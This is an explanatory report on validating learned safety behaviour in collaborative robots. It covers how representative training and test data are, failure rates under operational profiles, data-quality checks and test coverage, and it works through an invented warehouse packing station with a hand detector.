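# Validating safety-critical learned robot behaviour: training data, simulation and the real conditions of use

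## What has to be shown before a learned robot behaviour counts as safe

In human-robot collaboration, people and robots share a workspace without a fence, often working on the same task. Industrial robots have traditionally worked behind barriers because a heavy, fast-moving arm can injure anyone who steps into its path. Collaborative robots, or cobots, are lighter, slower arms designed to work next to people. They made up 10.5% of the 541,302 industrial robots installed in 2023, or roughly 57,000 machines, according to *how robots work alongside humans*, a summary from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety at work, cites a 2024 survey in which 10% of respondents in industry reported using cobots.

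Some of these robots now act on learned behaviour, meaning that their perception, prediction or movement comes from a model fitted to data instead of from rules that an engineer wrote. An engineer can check a rule by reading it, but the evidence that a fitted model is safe comes mainly from tests. These tests usually happen before the robot's actual work, in a different place and with different people, so it is difficult to show that the results apply to that work.

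### Sharing a space, a goal or a task

The scheme that EU-OSHA uses classifies how closely people and robots work together. In coexistence, they share only a space, as when a worker passes a mail-delivery robot in a hallway. In cooperation, they also share a goal but have separate tasks, as when a robot lays out parts that a person then assembles. In collaboration, they divide up the steps of one task, as when they lift and position a heavy object together. The robot federation adds a further degree, responsive collaboration, in which the robot adjusts to a person's movements in real time.

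Most installations today are at the lower end, with coexistence and turn-taking the common arrangements, according to an IFR infographic. Learning has most to offer at the upper end, where testing is also hardest. IFR (2020) warned that a robot that adjusts to a worker is not completely predictable, so its user has to make sure that every motion it might make meets the safety requirements.

Different people can also have different relationships to the same robot. Onnasch and Roesler (2020), in *A Taxonomy to Structure and Analyze Human–Robot Interaction*, distinguish the collaborator and the cooperator from the bystander, who is near the robot but has no need to interact with it. Their example is a hospital visitor who meets a robot carrying laundry. To keep out of its way, the visitor still needs some idea of where the robot will go, but has probably not been trained to predict this.

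### What robots learn, and how

Much of what a robot learns for this kind of work is how to detect people, predict their movement and choose its own actions. A policy is the learned rule that turns what a robot senses into its next action. Semeraro, Griffiths and Cangelosi (2021), in *Human-robot collaboration and machine learning*, reviewed 45 experiments from 2015 to 2020, all with a real robot and a real person. In one, a robot modelled a person's motion so that each could touch different coloured pads without colliding, and 94.6% of the trials succeeded. In another, a robot helped a person assemble a chair by predicting the next step.

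A detector usually learns from labelled examples, here images in which people have marked the hands. A policy can learn from demonstration: someone guides the arm by hand or steers it remotely many times, and engineers fit a model to the recordings. Many cobots also accept hand guiding as plain programming, in which the arm replays one path without learning. In reinforcement learning, the robot learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good outcomes and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. One robot in the review learned in this way to hold one end of a plank, with a person at the other end, so that a ball balanced on top did not fall. People can also give feedback by rating or correcting what the robot does. In an assembly experiment that Semeraro and colleagues list, the worker could step in and change the robot's decisions while it was learning.

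These components run in sequence, so a mistake in one becomes an input to the next. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. The perception software misclassified the situation, so the planning software pulled the car over when it should have stayed still.

### Keeping a distance and limiting force

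Two protections are common when a robot and a person move at the same time. The first is speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors track how far away the person is and the robot slows or stops if the gap becomes too small. EU-OSHA explains that the required gap depends on how fast both are moving, how quickly the controls and brakes respond, and how accurately the sensors measure. The second, power and force limiting, allows contact but keeps it too gentle to injure. The allowable force depends on the part of the body and on whether the robot can trap it against something solid. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, notes that designers often combine the two, so that the robot runs fast when nobody is near and slows, as someone approaches, to a speed at which a collision would do no harm.

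Each of these is a safety function, a function whose failure would directly raise the risk of injury. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery defines the term similarly, and its definition of a safety component expressly includes software. Designers have mostly built safety functions from certified sensors, brakes and fixed limits. These parts form a conventional safety layer when they limit the robot regardless of what its learned part commands. The harder case is a safety function that itself depends on something learned.

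### A packing station

This example and its numbers are invented. In a warehouse, a robot arm picks parts from a tray and passes them to a worker, who packs them into cartons. The arm moves at 1 metre per second when nobody is close. A learned detector checks images from a camera above the bench for hands. When it detects a hand within 0.9 metres of the arm, the controller slows the arm to 0.25 metres per second. Engineers have measured the force of a blow to the hand at both speeds, and it is within the allowable limit only at the lower speed.

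The engineers calculate the figure of 0.9 metres by assuming that a hand reaches out at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards it. The camera, detector and controller together need 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm needs another 0.25 seconds to slow down. In those 0.35 seconds the hand covers 0.56 metres and the arm about 0.26. Adding 0.05 metres for measurement error brings the total to 0.87, which the engineers round up.

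If the arm did not slow down, it and the hand would close the 0.9 metres between them in just under 0.35 seconds, so if a detector recognises the hand 0.3 seconds late, they will meet before the arm begins to brake.

The firm could avoid relying on the detector by running the arm at 0.25 metres per second all day, or by fitting a certified laser scanner that stops the arm whenever anything enters the zone. Both would reduce output, since the arm would either move slowly even with nobody near it or stop for every passing carton. This loss of output is the commercial reason for wanting a detector that can tell a hand from a carton.

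### Meeting the specification and being fit for use

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification, while validation means checking that it does what is needed in its intended use. NASA's systems engineering guidance ties verification to each "shall" statement in the requirements, and validation to the intended purpose and environment and to typical users.

At the packing station, the specification might require the arm to slow to 0.25 metres per second within 0.35 seconds of a hand entering the zone. An engineer can verify this with a dummy hand and a timer. But if a packer bends down to pick up a roll of tape and comes up head first beside the arm, with no hand in view, the arm could hit the packer in the face at full speed and still meet its specification. OSHA's guidance says a robot should not touch the face at all. The specification is wrong because it covers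 only hands, and checking the arm against it would not reveal that.

Even extremely thorough verification can leave open whether a system is safe in its real conditions of use. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) describes a safety monitor for shared workspaces whose program comes with machine-checked mathematical proofs. The monitor assigns a risk level to the current state of the work and selects the matching response. The paper's case study covers seven representative states, from a robot working alone to an emergency. The proofs are good evidence that the program handles a given state according to its rules. Validation has to establish whether a camera in a busy warehouse would detect the state correctly and whether those rules would protect the people there.

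Validation always applies to a particular operational context, meaning the robot's actual task, its location, the working conditions and the people around it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) leaves the term "collaborative robot" out of ISO 10218-1, its safety standard for industrial robots, on the ground that only an application can be verified and validated as collaborative. An arm that is safe when passing cardboard sleeves may be dangerous when passing knives. OSHA advises assessing the risks of two identical robots in the same plant separately, since one may stand by a wall and the other by a walkway. ISO 10218-1 also assumes workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults, so meeting it does not show that a robot is safe to use in a shop.

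*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a review of software testing in robotics, says that safety tests concern harm under defined conditions and often lack universal pass marks, so their results have to be judged in context. Defining those conditions matters more for robots that act on their own than for older machines. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* explains that designers of older machines could trust a human overseer to react safely when something unexpected happened. At the packing station, the only person watching the arm is the packer, who is also busy packing.

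### The argument from tests to safety

Suppose the firm has three sets of results. The detector found 9,990 of 10,000 hands in images held back from training. In a simulator, the arm completed 100,000 handovers to a simulated person without a fast contact, meaning a touch on the hand at more than 0.25 metres per second. In a laboratory, ten of the firm's own engineers took 500 parts from the real arm, also without a fast contact. The firm would like to conclude from these results that fast contacts will be rarer than some stated rate when packers use the arm in the warehouse.

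None of the results comes from packers or from the warehouse. The conclusion follows only with the help of six premises:

1. The data stand for the conditions of use.
2. The simulator predicts what the real robot does.
3. The people in the tests, simulated or recruited, resemble the real users.
4. The results hold in the real place and task.
5. There were enough trials for the failure rate claimed.
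6. Someone will catch later changes that affect safety.

The argument needs all six to be true. If one is false, the arm may still be safe, but the firm's tests are no longer good reason to believe so. Strong evidence for one also can't make up for a gap in another. If the simulator has the wrong braking time, for example, running it a million more times won't correct the error.

If a hand detector is tested on 10,000 images and misses ten hands, its overall score is 99.9%. But if only 20 of the images show black gloves and all ten misses are among them, the detector misses half of the black-gloved hands. A firm whose night shift wears black gloves would then learn almost nothing from the overall score about how well the detector works on that shift.

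The simulator might leave out a delay caused by the camera's cable. In simulation, each image reaches the detector instantly, but on the real robot it arrives 0.15 seconds later. In that time, the hand and arm move another 0.39 metres towards each other before braking starts, and the arm is still moving at about 0.7 metres per second when they meet. The 500 laboratory handovers could easily fail to reveal this if nobody reached out quickly while the arm was at full speed.

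Those handovers have their own weakness because engineers took part in them, and people who built the arm know when it will offer a part and wait for it. A temporary worker on a first shift may grab early. Khan, Tumrani and colleagues (2026), in *Human-centric digital twins in industry 5.0*, point out that people and automated systems may interpret the same situation differently. For example, a packer could mistake a pause in the arm's motion for the end of the handover and reach past the arm for the tape. Long experience does not remove the problem. OSHA describes over-familiarity as the most common problem among people who program, troubleshoot and maintain robots, because it leads them to put themselves in hazardous positions.

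Even with the right people, a test in the wrong place can give misleading results. In the warehouse, the bench stands beside a walkway, a stack of cartons hides part of it from the camera, and a colleague leans across from behind the stack to borrow a pen. The laboratory had neither the walkway nor the cartons. Onnasch and Roesler cite a milder example, in which children enjoyed playing with a robot in the laboratory. When researchers took the same robot into the field, most of the children gradually became bored with it, and it got stuck in new ways.

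The number of trials matters separately from all of this. Suppose that one handover in 10,000 ends in a fast contact. A run of 500 handovers then has about a 95% chance of showing none. At 2,000 handovers a shift, the packers would suffer one roughly every five shifts. (How low the rate ought to be is a further question, and the arithmetic does not settle it.)

Finally, suppose everything held when the arm started work, but six months later the warehouse changes its glove supplier or the detector's maker sends out a retrained version. OSHA recommends periodic tests to confirm that the conditions of use have not changed since installation. It also recommends comparing checksums, short codes computed from the safety settings, as a quick way to detect changes to those settings. A checksum would reveal a new speed limit but not new gloves, because the gloves change nothing in the controller.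 The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from a research centre at the University of York, requires the description of the environment to stay correct while the robot is in operation. For the packing station, someone therefore has to know that the description includes gloves.

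## What it means for training data to be representative

The firm's argument for the packing station starts from the premise that its data stand for the conditions of use, or, as engineers usually say, that the data are representative. "Representative" has several meanings, and a data set can satisfy one but fail another, so nobody can check the claim until whoever makes it says which meaning they intend.

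### What people mean by the word

In four papers published in 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller examined how the term "representative" is used in everyday writing, science and statistics. They found nine uses, according to *Statistics and language*, a statistics course text. In one of these, a writer calls data representative as praise, without giving a reason. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) built on this work for machine learning and reduced the usable meanings to three: a sample that reflects the population, a sample that covers it, and a set of typical examples.

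A random sample of the conditions of use contains each condition in roughly the proportion in which it occurs during the work. The firm could get such a sample by saving images from the bench camera at random moments throughout a year. If packers wear gloves 30% of the time, about 30% of the images will show gloves.

A coverage set contains every kind of case that matters, in any proportions. To build one, someone lists the kinds (a bare hand, a gloved hand, a hand holding a tape gun, the hands of two people at once) and collects images of each.

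A set of typical cases might contain clear images of average-sized bare hands reaching for a part. Bethlehem (2009), in *The rise of survey sampling*, describes nineteenth-century surveys that collected information only on typical people, following the statistician Adolphe Quetelet's idea of the "average man". Typical cases are useful for explaining a job to a newcomer, but they are poor evidence of safety because they leave out the unusual cases, where a detector is most likely to fail. *Hand tracking for immersive virtual reality* (2021) warns that tracking designed for an average user may not work at all for large parts of society, for instance if the cameras do not image every skin tone well.

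Most published data sets aim at coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read 108 papers that introduced data sets at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021, and 61% of them appealed to coverage, while 14% presented the data as a miniature of some population. Safety standards lean towards frequencies. ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, defines representativeness by how the data are distributed. The European aviation regulator asks for both properties under separate names, according to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026): "representativeness" means sampling by a prescribed distribution, and "completeness" means covering the whole operating domain. (The EU's AI Act asks for "sufficiently representative" data, which leaves more room for argument.)

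### From frequencies to a failure rate

Frequencies matter because they determine how often a system fails in use. Reliability engineers divide the situations that a system meets into classes, and call the classes together with their frequencies an operational profile. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) recommends choosing the classes so that the cases within each are about equally difficult. If class *k* makes up a share *p*ₖ of the work, and the system fails in a share *f*ₖ of the cases in that class, the expected failure rate in use is

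*R* = *p*₁*f*₁ + *p*₂*f*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*f*ₙ

A system's overall score on a test set will differ from its score in real work unless the test set contains each condition in the same proportion as the work does, or the system performs equally well in every condition.

| | Miss rate | Share of test images | Share of winter work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hands | 0.2% | 98% | 40% |
| Gloved hands | 4% | 2% | 60% |
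| **Overall miss rate** | | **0.28%** | **2.48%** |

The miss rate in the test is 0.98 × 0.2% + 0.02 × 4%, or 0.28%. In winter it is 0.40 × 0.2% + 0.60 × 4%, or 2.48%, nearly nine times as high. At 2,000 handovers a shift, with one hand entering the zone each time, the detector would miss about 50 hands a shift in winter, compared with the five or six expected from the test result. The detector is the same in both calculations, and only the proportions differ. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, calls this dependence on one particular profile a main problem of reliability testing.

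*Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) measures the mismatch between a test set and real use by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class shares. Here it is half of 0.58 + 0.58, or 0.58. The difference in failure rate between the test set and real use cannot exceed this distance multiplied by the spread between the failure rates of the best and worst classes, which here is 3.8 percentage points. With only two classes, the difference equals that product, 2.2 points. A mismatch is therefore harmless if the detector does equally well in every class, but even a modest one matters if the detector does very badly in one class.

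The firm also has to find out how often packers wear gloves. If 30 of 50 randomly timed winter images show gloves, the true share could plausibly be from 45% to 74%, which puts the miss rate between about 1.9% and 3.0%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues similarly report representativeness as a range, because the true frequencies are unknown. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) is stricter, stating that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population without knowing the population's distribution. The firm can still put an upper limit on the miss rate without knowing how often packers wear gloves. The overall rate is a weighted average of the class rates, so if those are right, it can't exceed the highest of them, which is 4%.

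That condition can fail because the "gloved hands" group mixes different kinds of glove. Suppose three quarters of the gloved test images show white gloves, of which the detector misses 2%, and a quarter show black gloves, of which it misses 10%. The combined miss rate is the 4% in the table. If the warehouse issues only black gloves, the miss rate for gloved hands rises to 10% and the winter total to about 6.1%, although the share of gloved hands has not changed. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) describes the same effect in software that checks whether a robot has completed its task. As the robot learns, the mix of cases within one named type of failure changes, so the share that the software misses can change even if the software stays the same.

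### Gloves in a real experiment

A model that detects hands can perform worse on gloved hands if its training data contains no gloves. In *Testing Human-Hand Segmentation on In-Distribution and Out-of-Distribution Data*, Jalayer, Chen and colleagues (2025) filmed people working beside an industrial arm and tested models that mark which pixels belong to a hand. They trained the models on four existing data sets and scored how well the marked area overlapped the actual hand, with 1 being a perfect match. A model trained on EgoHands, a set of everyday scenes without work gloves, scored 0.36 on one operator's bare hands and 0.18 on gloved hands. Models trained on two other sets without gloves had similar drops. The model trained on the fourth set, HAGS, which includes gloves, scored 0.48 on bare hands and 0.47 on gloved hands.

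Each figure is based on only 20 images, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain. The overlap scores also can't be used directly in the formula, because they aren't miss rates. But the drop appeared for all three sets that lacked gloves and almost disappeared for the one that included them.

### A fall, a prosthetic hand and an unrecorded factor

Suppose someone trips and falls into the arm's workspace once in 200,000 handovers, or about once in 100 shifts. A random sample of 10,000 images, one per handover, has a 95% chance of containing no falls. Even if the detector missed half of all falls, this would add only 0.00025 percentage points to the overall miss rate. The formula also treats every failure alike, even though a missed fall may put a head in front of the arm rather than a hand. A random sample is nearly useless for this case, and a set of typical cases excludes falls by design.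 Being representative in the sense of coverage helps here, because the firm can list types of fall and stage them with a dummy. It should report the result for falls separately, because averaging it into the overall miss rate would hide it.

*The Collection of a Human Robot Collaboration Dataset for Cooperative Assembly* (Sharma, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents HAGS, a dataset that covers a rare danger of this kind. The setting is a glovebox, a sealed chamber in which workers handle hazardous material through built-in gloves, so a bare hand appears only when a glove tears. The researchers nevertheless filmed half of their videos with bare hands and kept those for testing. One model trained on gloved hands scored an overlap of 0.80 on gloved hands and 0.57 on bare ones. A sample that matched ordinary glovebox work would have contained almost no bare hands, and so almost no evidence of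 this drop.

Representativeness also depends on whose frequencies are used. Suppose one packer in 50 has a prosthetic hand, and the detector misses that hand 30% of the time and the other packers' hands 0.2% of the time. The miss rate across the firm is about 0.8%, but for the packer who reaches with the prosthesis all day it is 30%, and only the second figure describes the risk to that person. Software designed for a standard hand can fail in this way. *Inclusive Hand Pose Estimation via Topology-Aware Distillation and Progressive Kinematic Reasoning* (2026) describes a pilot with three men who had missing fingers, and reports trials in which a gesture recogniser failed with a standard method of locating the joints but worked with one designed for incomplete hands. The pilot shows that the problem exists but is too small to show how common it is.

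Coverage is measured against a list of factors, so it cannot account for a factor that nobody thought to record. Even an expert may not guess the missing factor. In *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025), changing the height of the table cut a robot's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. Jalayer and colleagues' results also suggest that unlisted factors affect performance. Every model scored above 0.80 on held-back images from its own data set, but none reached 0.50 on new images involving a different robot, room and cameras, even for conditions that its training data nominally contained.

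Random sampling is stronger here. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) describes an early dispute between statisticians who sampled at random and others who picked samples by hand to match known averages. A hand-picked sample matches on the chosen variables and, with luck, on whatever correlates with them. The statistician Margaret Hogg argued that only a random sample justifies drawing conclusions about variables nobody can check from those someone has checked. At the packing station, images from random moments would include the bench at its various heights in roughly the right proportions, even if nobody had measured the bench. The total would be right for that year, but nobody would know to recalculate it when a new bench arrived.

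The protection also depends on sampling the real work while the robot is running, because packers may reach differently when the arm is there. Repeated trials in one laboratory set-up don't provide this protection because they sample only a single environment, which *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) calls a degenerate distribution.

### Training data can be lopsided, but test data need known weights

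Engineers use training data to produce a good model, so the data need not match the proportions of real work. If falls are rare and dangerous, engineers can stage thousands of them. *BlinkMimic* (2026) uses this approach in simulation to train a humanoid robot to follow recorded movements. It starts 15% of practice attempts at or shortly before places where the current policy fails under deployment conditions. It finds those places in separate runs, because failures during training come from a noisier, randomised version of the policy and would direct practice to the wrong places.

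Over-sampling unusual cases can raise a model's error on the population the sample came from, as Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found with US census records. They trained models to predict Californians' incomes from two kinds of sample, each with 31,306 people. One kept the state's proportions of age, sex and race. The other, a coverage sample, included more unusual people, those whose records had few close neighbours. On other Californians, the proportional sample gave the lower error, 0.79 against 0.83. Outside California, the coverage sample did better in 41 of 50 places (the other 49 states and Puerto Rico). Income prediction is very different from hand detection, but the trade-off is relevant to a firm that wants one detector for many warehouses.

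The purpose of test data is to estimate a rate, so the proportions of different cases in it matter. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, say that a realistic test gives each class of demand a number of trials proportional to its frequency in use. Testers can depart from these proportions and correct for it afterwards if they know what the departure is. Survey statisticians do this routinely. As de Waal and Scholtus (2023) explain, Horvitz and Thompson showed in 1952 how to estimate a total when some units were more likely to be selected than others, by weighting each unit in inverse proportion to its chance of inclusion.

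This is a reason to over-sample gloved hands deliberately when testing the detector. A test set of 10,000 images with 2% gloves contains 200 gloved hands. Eight misses among them give the rate of 4%, but the true rate could plausibly lie between 1.7% and 7.7%. If half of the images show gloves and the detector misses 200 of those 5,000, the range narrows to about 3.5% to 4.6%. The raw miss rate on this test set is 2.1%, which matches neither the summer nor the winter rate. Weighting gloved hands by 60% and bare hands by 40% gives the winter figure of 2.48% again, with much less uncertainty.

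Engineers often add images to a test set because a packer reported a miss or because an image looked difficult. Such a set is good for finding faults, but its score does not estimate accuracy in the warehouse if the weights needed to correct for this selection are unknown. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) treats finding failures and assessing reliability as two distinct types of testing. It also cites a method that uses clues about likely misclassifications to choose test cases and still gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy, so searching for difficult cases need not bias the estimate if the sampling rule is explicit. However, weighting cannot correct for a class that has no test images.

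A model can be unsafe even if its training data match the work perfectly. Ordinary training reduces average error, so the model can score well overall and still fail on a rare class. The data may also lack the information the model needs, as when a camera records almost no difference between a black glove and the black tray it rests on. Wrong labels would also train the model to make errors, even if the sample were perfect. Separate tests are therefore needed to establish how the model behaves.

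### Size, diversity, balance and fairness

People often present other virtues of a data set, most commonly its size, as representativeness. Chasalow and Levy recount that George Gallup, the American pollster, said the *Literary Digest* magazine's forecast of the 1936 presidential election failed because the magazine focused on how many people replied and neglected who they were. More recently, the model that Jalayer and colleagues trained on HAGS, a hand data set with 1,728 labelled images, beat the one trained on a set of 117,000 in every condition they tried. The larger set was computer-generated and showed hands mainly from above, while the test camera stood at the side. Sharma and colleagues also got poor results from the larger set, and suggest that a smaller, more representative part of it might have worked better.

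A training set can be diverse in ways that do not matter for the robot's job. Images of bare hands from 50 countries, for example, would be diverse but contain no gloves. The HAGS dataset has ten participants of varied appearance but only one brand of glove. The HAGS paper points out that gloves yellow with age, and it includes no tests of how representative the images are.

A balanced set has the same number of examples in each class. Jalayer and colleagues chose 20 images per condition from each camera, which is a sensible way to compare conditions. But two of their eight conditions involve rare gestures such as interlocked fingers, so an average over the whole set would apply to a workplace where a quarter of scenes contain such gestures.

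Fairness is judged by how a model's errors are distributed across groups. One common definition, equal opportunity, would require the detector to find the same share of hands in every group. A faithful random sample does not ensure this, because it gives the model few examples of a small group to learn from. In the census experiment, the coverage sample reduced the disparity between White and Native American people on both fairness measures, although Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard warn that coverage sampling will not always help. Meeting the definition does not ensure safety either. A detector that missed 4% of hands in every group would meet it, but packers with bare hands would be worse off than before.

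## Measuring the quality and coverage of training data

Training a detector on the right proportion of gloved hands does little good if half of the gloves are mislabelled. Before the firm at the packing station relies on its data, it has to check the records for mistakes and count how often each condition appears.

### Mistakes in the records

*A roadmap for improving data quality through standards for collaborative intelligence* (Mehak, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) combines existing international standards into a procedure for checking data. ISO/IEC 25012 lists 15 properties that data can have, including accuracy, completeness, consistency and traceability. ISO 8000-61 describes how to manage data quality by setting requirements, identifying risks, monitoring collection and reporting unresolved issues. (A newer series, ISO/IEC 5259, published from 2024, deals specifically with data for analytics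 and machine learning.) The roadmap applies the procedure to two experiments. In the first, people guided a robot arm by hand to teach it simple tasks while a camera tracked their posture. In the second, people steered a remote arm fitted with a hot cutting wire while sensors recorded their brain activity and gaze, so that a model could estimate their mental workload.

The usual check on labels is to have two people label the same images independently. Cohen's kappa measures how much they agree beyond what chance would produce, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 on 102 images. The researchers still had to drop 75 other test images labelled "powered" because the source data set describes its wheelchairs as self-propelled.

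Measuring agreement between labellers also won't reveal errors that both of them make. Suppose 200 images each show one black-gloved hand, and both labellers overlook 40 of the hands because the glove blends into the tray. The detector misses those 40 and 10 more. Its miss rate measured against the labels is 10 of 160, or about 6%, but its true miss rate is 50 of 200, or 25%.

Training data can have gaps when something blocks a sensor. In the hand-guiding experiment, the camera sometimes lost sight of part of the person's body, and the researchers filled the gaps by smoothing, which is reasonable if they are very short. For measurements of pupil size, Mehak and colleagues recommend marking any gap above 40 milliseconds as invalid. At the packing station, a hand moving at 1.6 metres per second covers about 6 centimetres in that time, but it could complete a whole reach during half a second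 behind a stack of cartons. Gaps are also likely when the data matter most, because the arm blocks the camera's view of a hand most easily when the two are close together.

Cleaning can remove good data along with bad. The roadmap warns that extreme values are common in measurements of people and may be normal variation, so the researchers used notes from the recording sessions to decide which ones to keep. A packer's sudden grab might look like a sensor glitch, and deleting it would remove a dangerous movement from the data. The researchers also coached participants to avoid unnecessary movement, which improves the signals from brain sensors, but they acknowledged that the data should include the movements people make in real operation. A firm has to decide how to balance clean signals against realistic movement.

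Robots usually combine several sensors, whose clocks have to match. The remote-control experiment recorded brain activity 500 times a second and gaze 60 times a second. Even with a shared timing protocol, the streams sometimes lost synchronisation, and the researchers had to realign them by hand, which was less precise. Their summary of applicable standards lists none for synchronisation. If the clocks of the camera and the arm at the packing station differed by 0.1 seconds, the recordings would misplace a fast-moving hand by 16 centimetres relative to the arm.

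Demonstrations can be recorded accurately and still teach a robot the wrong behaviour. For *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded people remotely controlling a two-armed robot while another person shared its workspace. In an early version of a waste-sorting task, the operators paused the arms when the person approached, and the trained policy frequently collided with people. When the operators instead consistently drew the arms back, the policy learned to avoid an approaching person. In another task, the person pointed at an object immediately after the instruction, and the policy learned to start before seeing the gesture. Varying the delay before the gesture by up to 30 seconds fixed this, and the resulting policy would wait up to four minutes.

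A record of where each example came from matters most when engineers divide data between training and testing. *A Confidence-Aware Multimodal Fusion Framework for Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which five people picked up workpieces. The researchers randomly assigned 80% of each person's recordings to training and 20% to testing, so the training data included everyone in the test. The result therefore cannot show how well the system would work for someone new. To test that, engineers have to keep all recordings of some people out of the training data, which they can do only if their records identify the person in each recording.

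### When the labels are opinions

A firm can also train a robot by making workers' ratings of its behaviour part of the reward. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of collecting such ratings in a virtual-reality experiment at the German Aerospace Center. The 44 participants sorted the contents of crates in a simulated workshop while a humanoid robot delivered and removed the crates. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on whether the robot had kept a sufficient distance. For 21 of them, the question appeared after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt, while the other 23 opened it whenever they wanted.

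Prompting people for ratings produced more of them, an average of 9.2 per person against 5.2, with no credible difference in mental workload. But 93% of the prompted ratings were positive, compared with 78% of the volunteered ones, and the volunteered ratings corresponded better to people's later questionnaire answers about how safe they had felt. The modelled difference in the strength of that relationship was 1.0, with a 95% credible interval from 0.13 to 1.9. There was weaker evidence that volunteered ratings also corresponded better to physical near-collisions, and the interval for that difference included zero.

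Some of the difference may come from the design of the prompt, which appeared just as part of the task was finished and so may have encouraged approval. The robot also always stopped a metre away, so the distance was technically "sufficient" even when it felt too close. The participants were a convenience sample from the institute, so the result may not carry over to packers. Coroiu and colleagues also excluded four people who gave no ratings, which shows a weakness of volunteered feedback, since a worker who feels unsafe may say nothing. A firm could collect both prompted and volunteered feedback and analyse them separately.

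### Counting combinations

Measuring coverage starts with a list of factors and their possible values. At the packing station, the list might include hand covering, lighting, direction of reach, arm position, height of the carton stack and colour of the parts. If each of the six factors has four values, there are 4,096 (4⁶) combinations. If staging one combination takes five minutes, staging them all would take about 341 hours.

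Pairwise testing needs far fewer cases than testing every combination. The tester chooses cases so that every value of each factor occurs at least once with every value of each other factor. Six factors with four values each make 15 pairs of factors, and each of these has 16 pairs of values, for a total of 240. One case covers 15 of these value pairs, such as a black glove with dim light, so 16 cases would be enough if no pair were repeated. With six factors some repetition is unavoidable, which raises the minimum to 19. About twenty well-chosen cases are therefore enough, and at five minutes each they take less than two hours.

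This smaller set of cases leaves out most combinations of three or more values. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six factors, each with 64 combinations of values, or 1,280 in all. Twenty cases can contain at most 400 of those, or 31%. If the detector fails only when a black glove, dim light and black parts coincide, a pairwise test is more likely than not to miss the failure.

Running each case once also gives little information about how often the detector fails. If it misses 10% of black-gloved hands in dim light, it will pass a single trial of that combination nine times in ten. Pairwise testing is good at finding combinations that nearly always cause failures, but it does not estimate a miss rate.

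A condition missing from the list can matter more than the calculated coverage. Song and colleagues trained their waste-sorting policy on recordings with one person and then tested it with two people standing side by side. The robot avoided a collision in 44 of 46 conflicts over space, and both collisions happened when the two people moved at the same time. A test plan that listed the number of people present, but not how many were moving, could have covered every pair of listed conditions and still missed these collisions.

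Measuring coverage against every possible combination of tasks can make it look too low. The HABIT recordings contain 157 different robot subtasks and 182 human ones, but only 308 of the 28,574 possible pairings, or about 1%. Most of the other pairings would never occur, such as a person laying out a napkin while the robot packs a stapler. A coverage percentage therefore means little until someone has removed the combinations that cannot happen in the robot's work.

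### Who appears in the collaboration data sets

Researchers who predict how people move around robots often rely on the same few public data sets. *Adaptive Interaction Network for Human Motion Prediction During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) uses three of them (CoMaD, CHICO and HARPER), which together contain about 3.6 hours of movement. In *LiHRA*, Plahl, Katranis and colleagues (2025) added a smaller set of laser scans with staged accidents.

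| Data set | Robot | People | Length | Setting or content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMaD | Arm | 9 | 1.0 hour | Kitchen tasks |
| CHICO | Arm | 20 | 1.9 hours | Assembly-line tasks |
| HARPER | Four-legged robot | 17 | 41 minutes | 15 kinds of action, ten involving contact |
| LiHRA | Arm | 1 | 7 minutes | One laboratory, six scenarios |
| HABIT | Two arms | 10 | 164 hours | One site, 60 tasks |

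Even the number of people in a data set can be uncertain. *Adaptive Interaction Network for Human Motion Prediction During Human-Robot Collaboration* lists nine people for CoMaD in its statistics but more than 14 in its description of the data set.

The number of images or scans gives a flattering impression of variety. CHICO has 169,325 frames, but they show 20 people, and the motion-prediction experiment tested its model on just four of them. If one worker in 50 has a prosthetic hand, a random group of 20 has about a two-thirds chance of including nobody who does. Few of these groups were random anyway. HABIT's ten operators all worked for the institution that made the data set. *GAZELOAD A Multimodal Eye-Tracking Dataset for Mental Workload in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) used healthy adults from a university, within a narrow age range. (Who takes part in user studies is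 a wider problem, which affects testing as well as training.)

Accidents are scarce in training data because researchers cannot ethically hurt people to record them. *Pose Forecasting in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022), the paper that introduced CHICO, reports 226 collisions among its hired operators. In LiHRA, an actor was told to behave as if the robot had struck them by accident. Plahl and colleagues recorded a safe and a dangerous version of each activity. This helps in developing a risk monitor, but someone expecting a collision may move differently from someone surprised by one.

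Results from HABIT give some idea of how much performance drops when training data covers only a few people. One policy succeeded in 91 of 120 trials with a familiar person in familiar clothing, but in 77 of 120 with two people who were not in the training data and had different body shapes. Most of the decline came from fumbled objects. The robot largely kept yielding to people but became worse at following pointing gestures. The new people also moved differently, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of movement and build.

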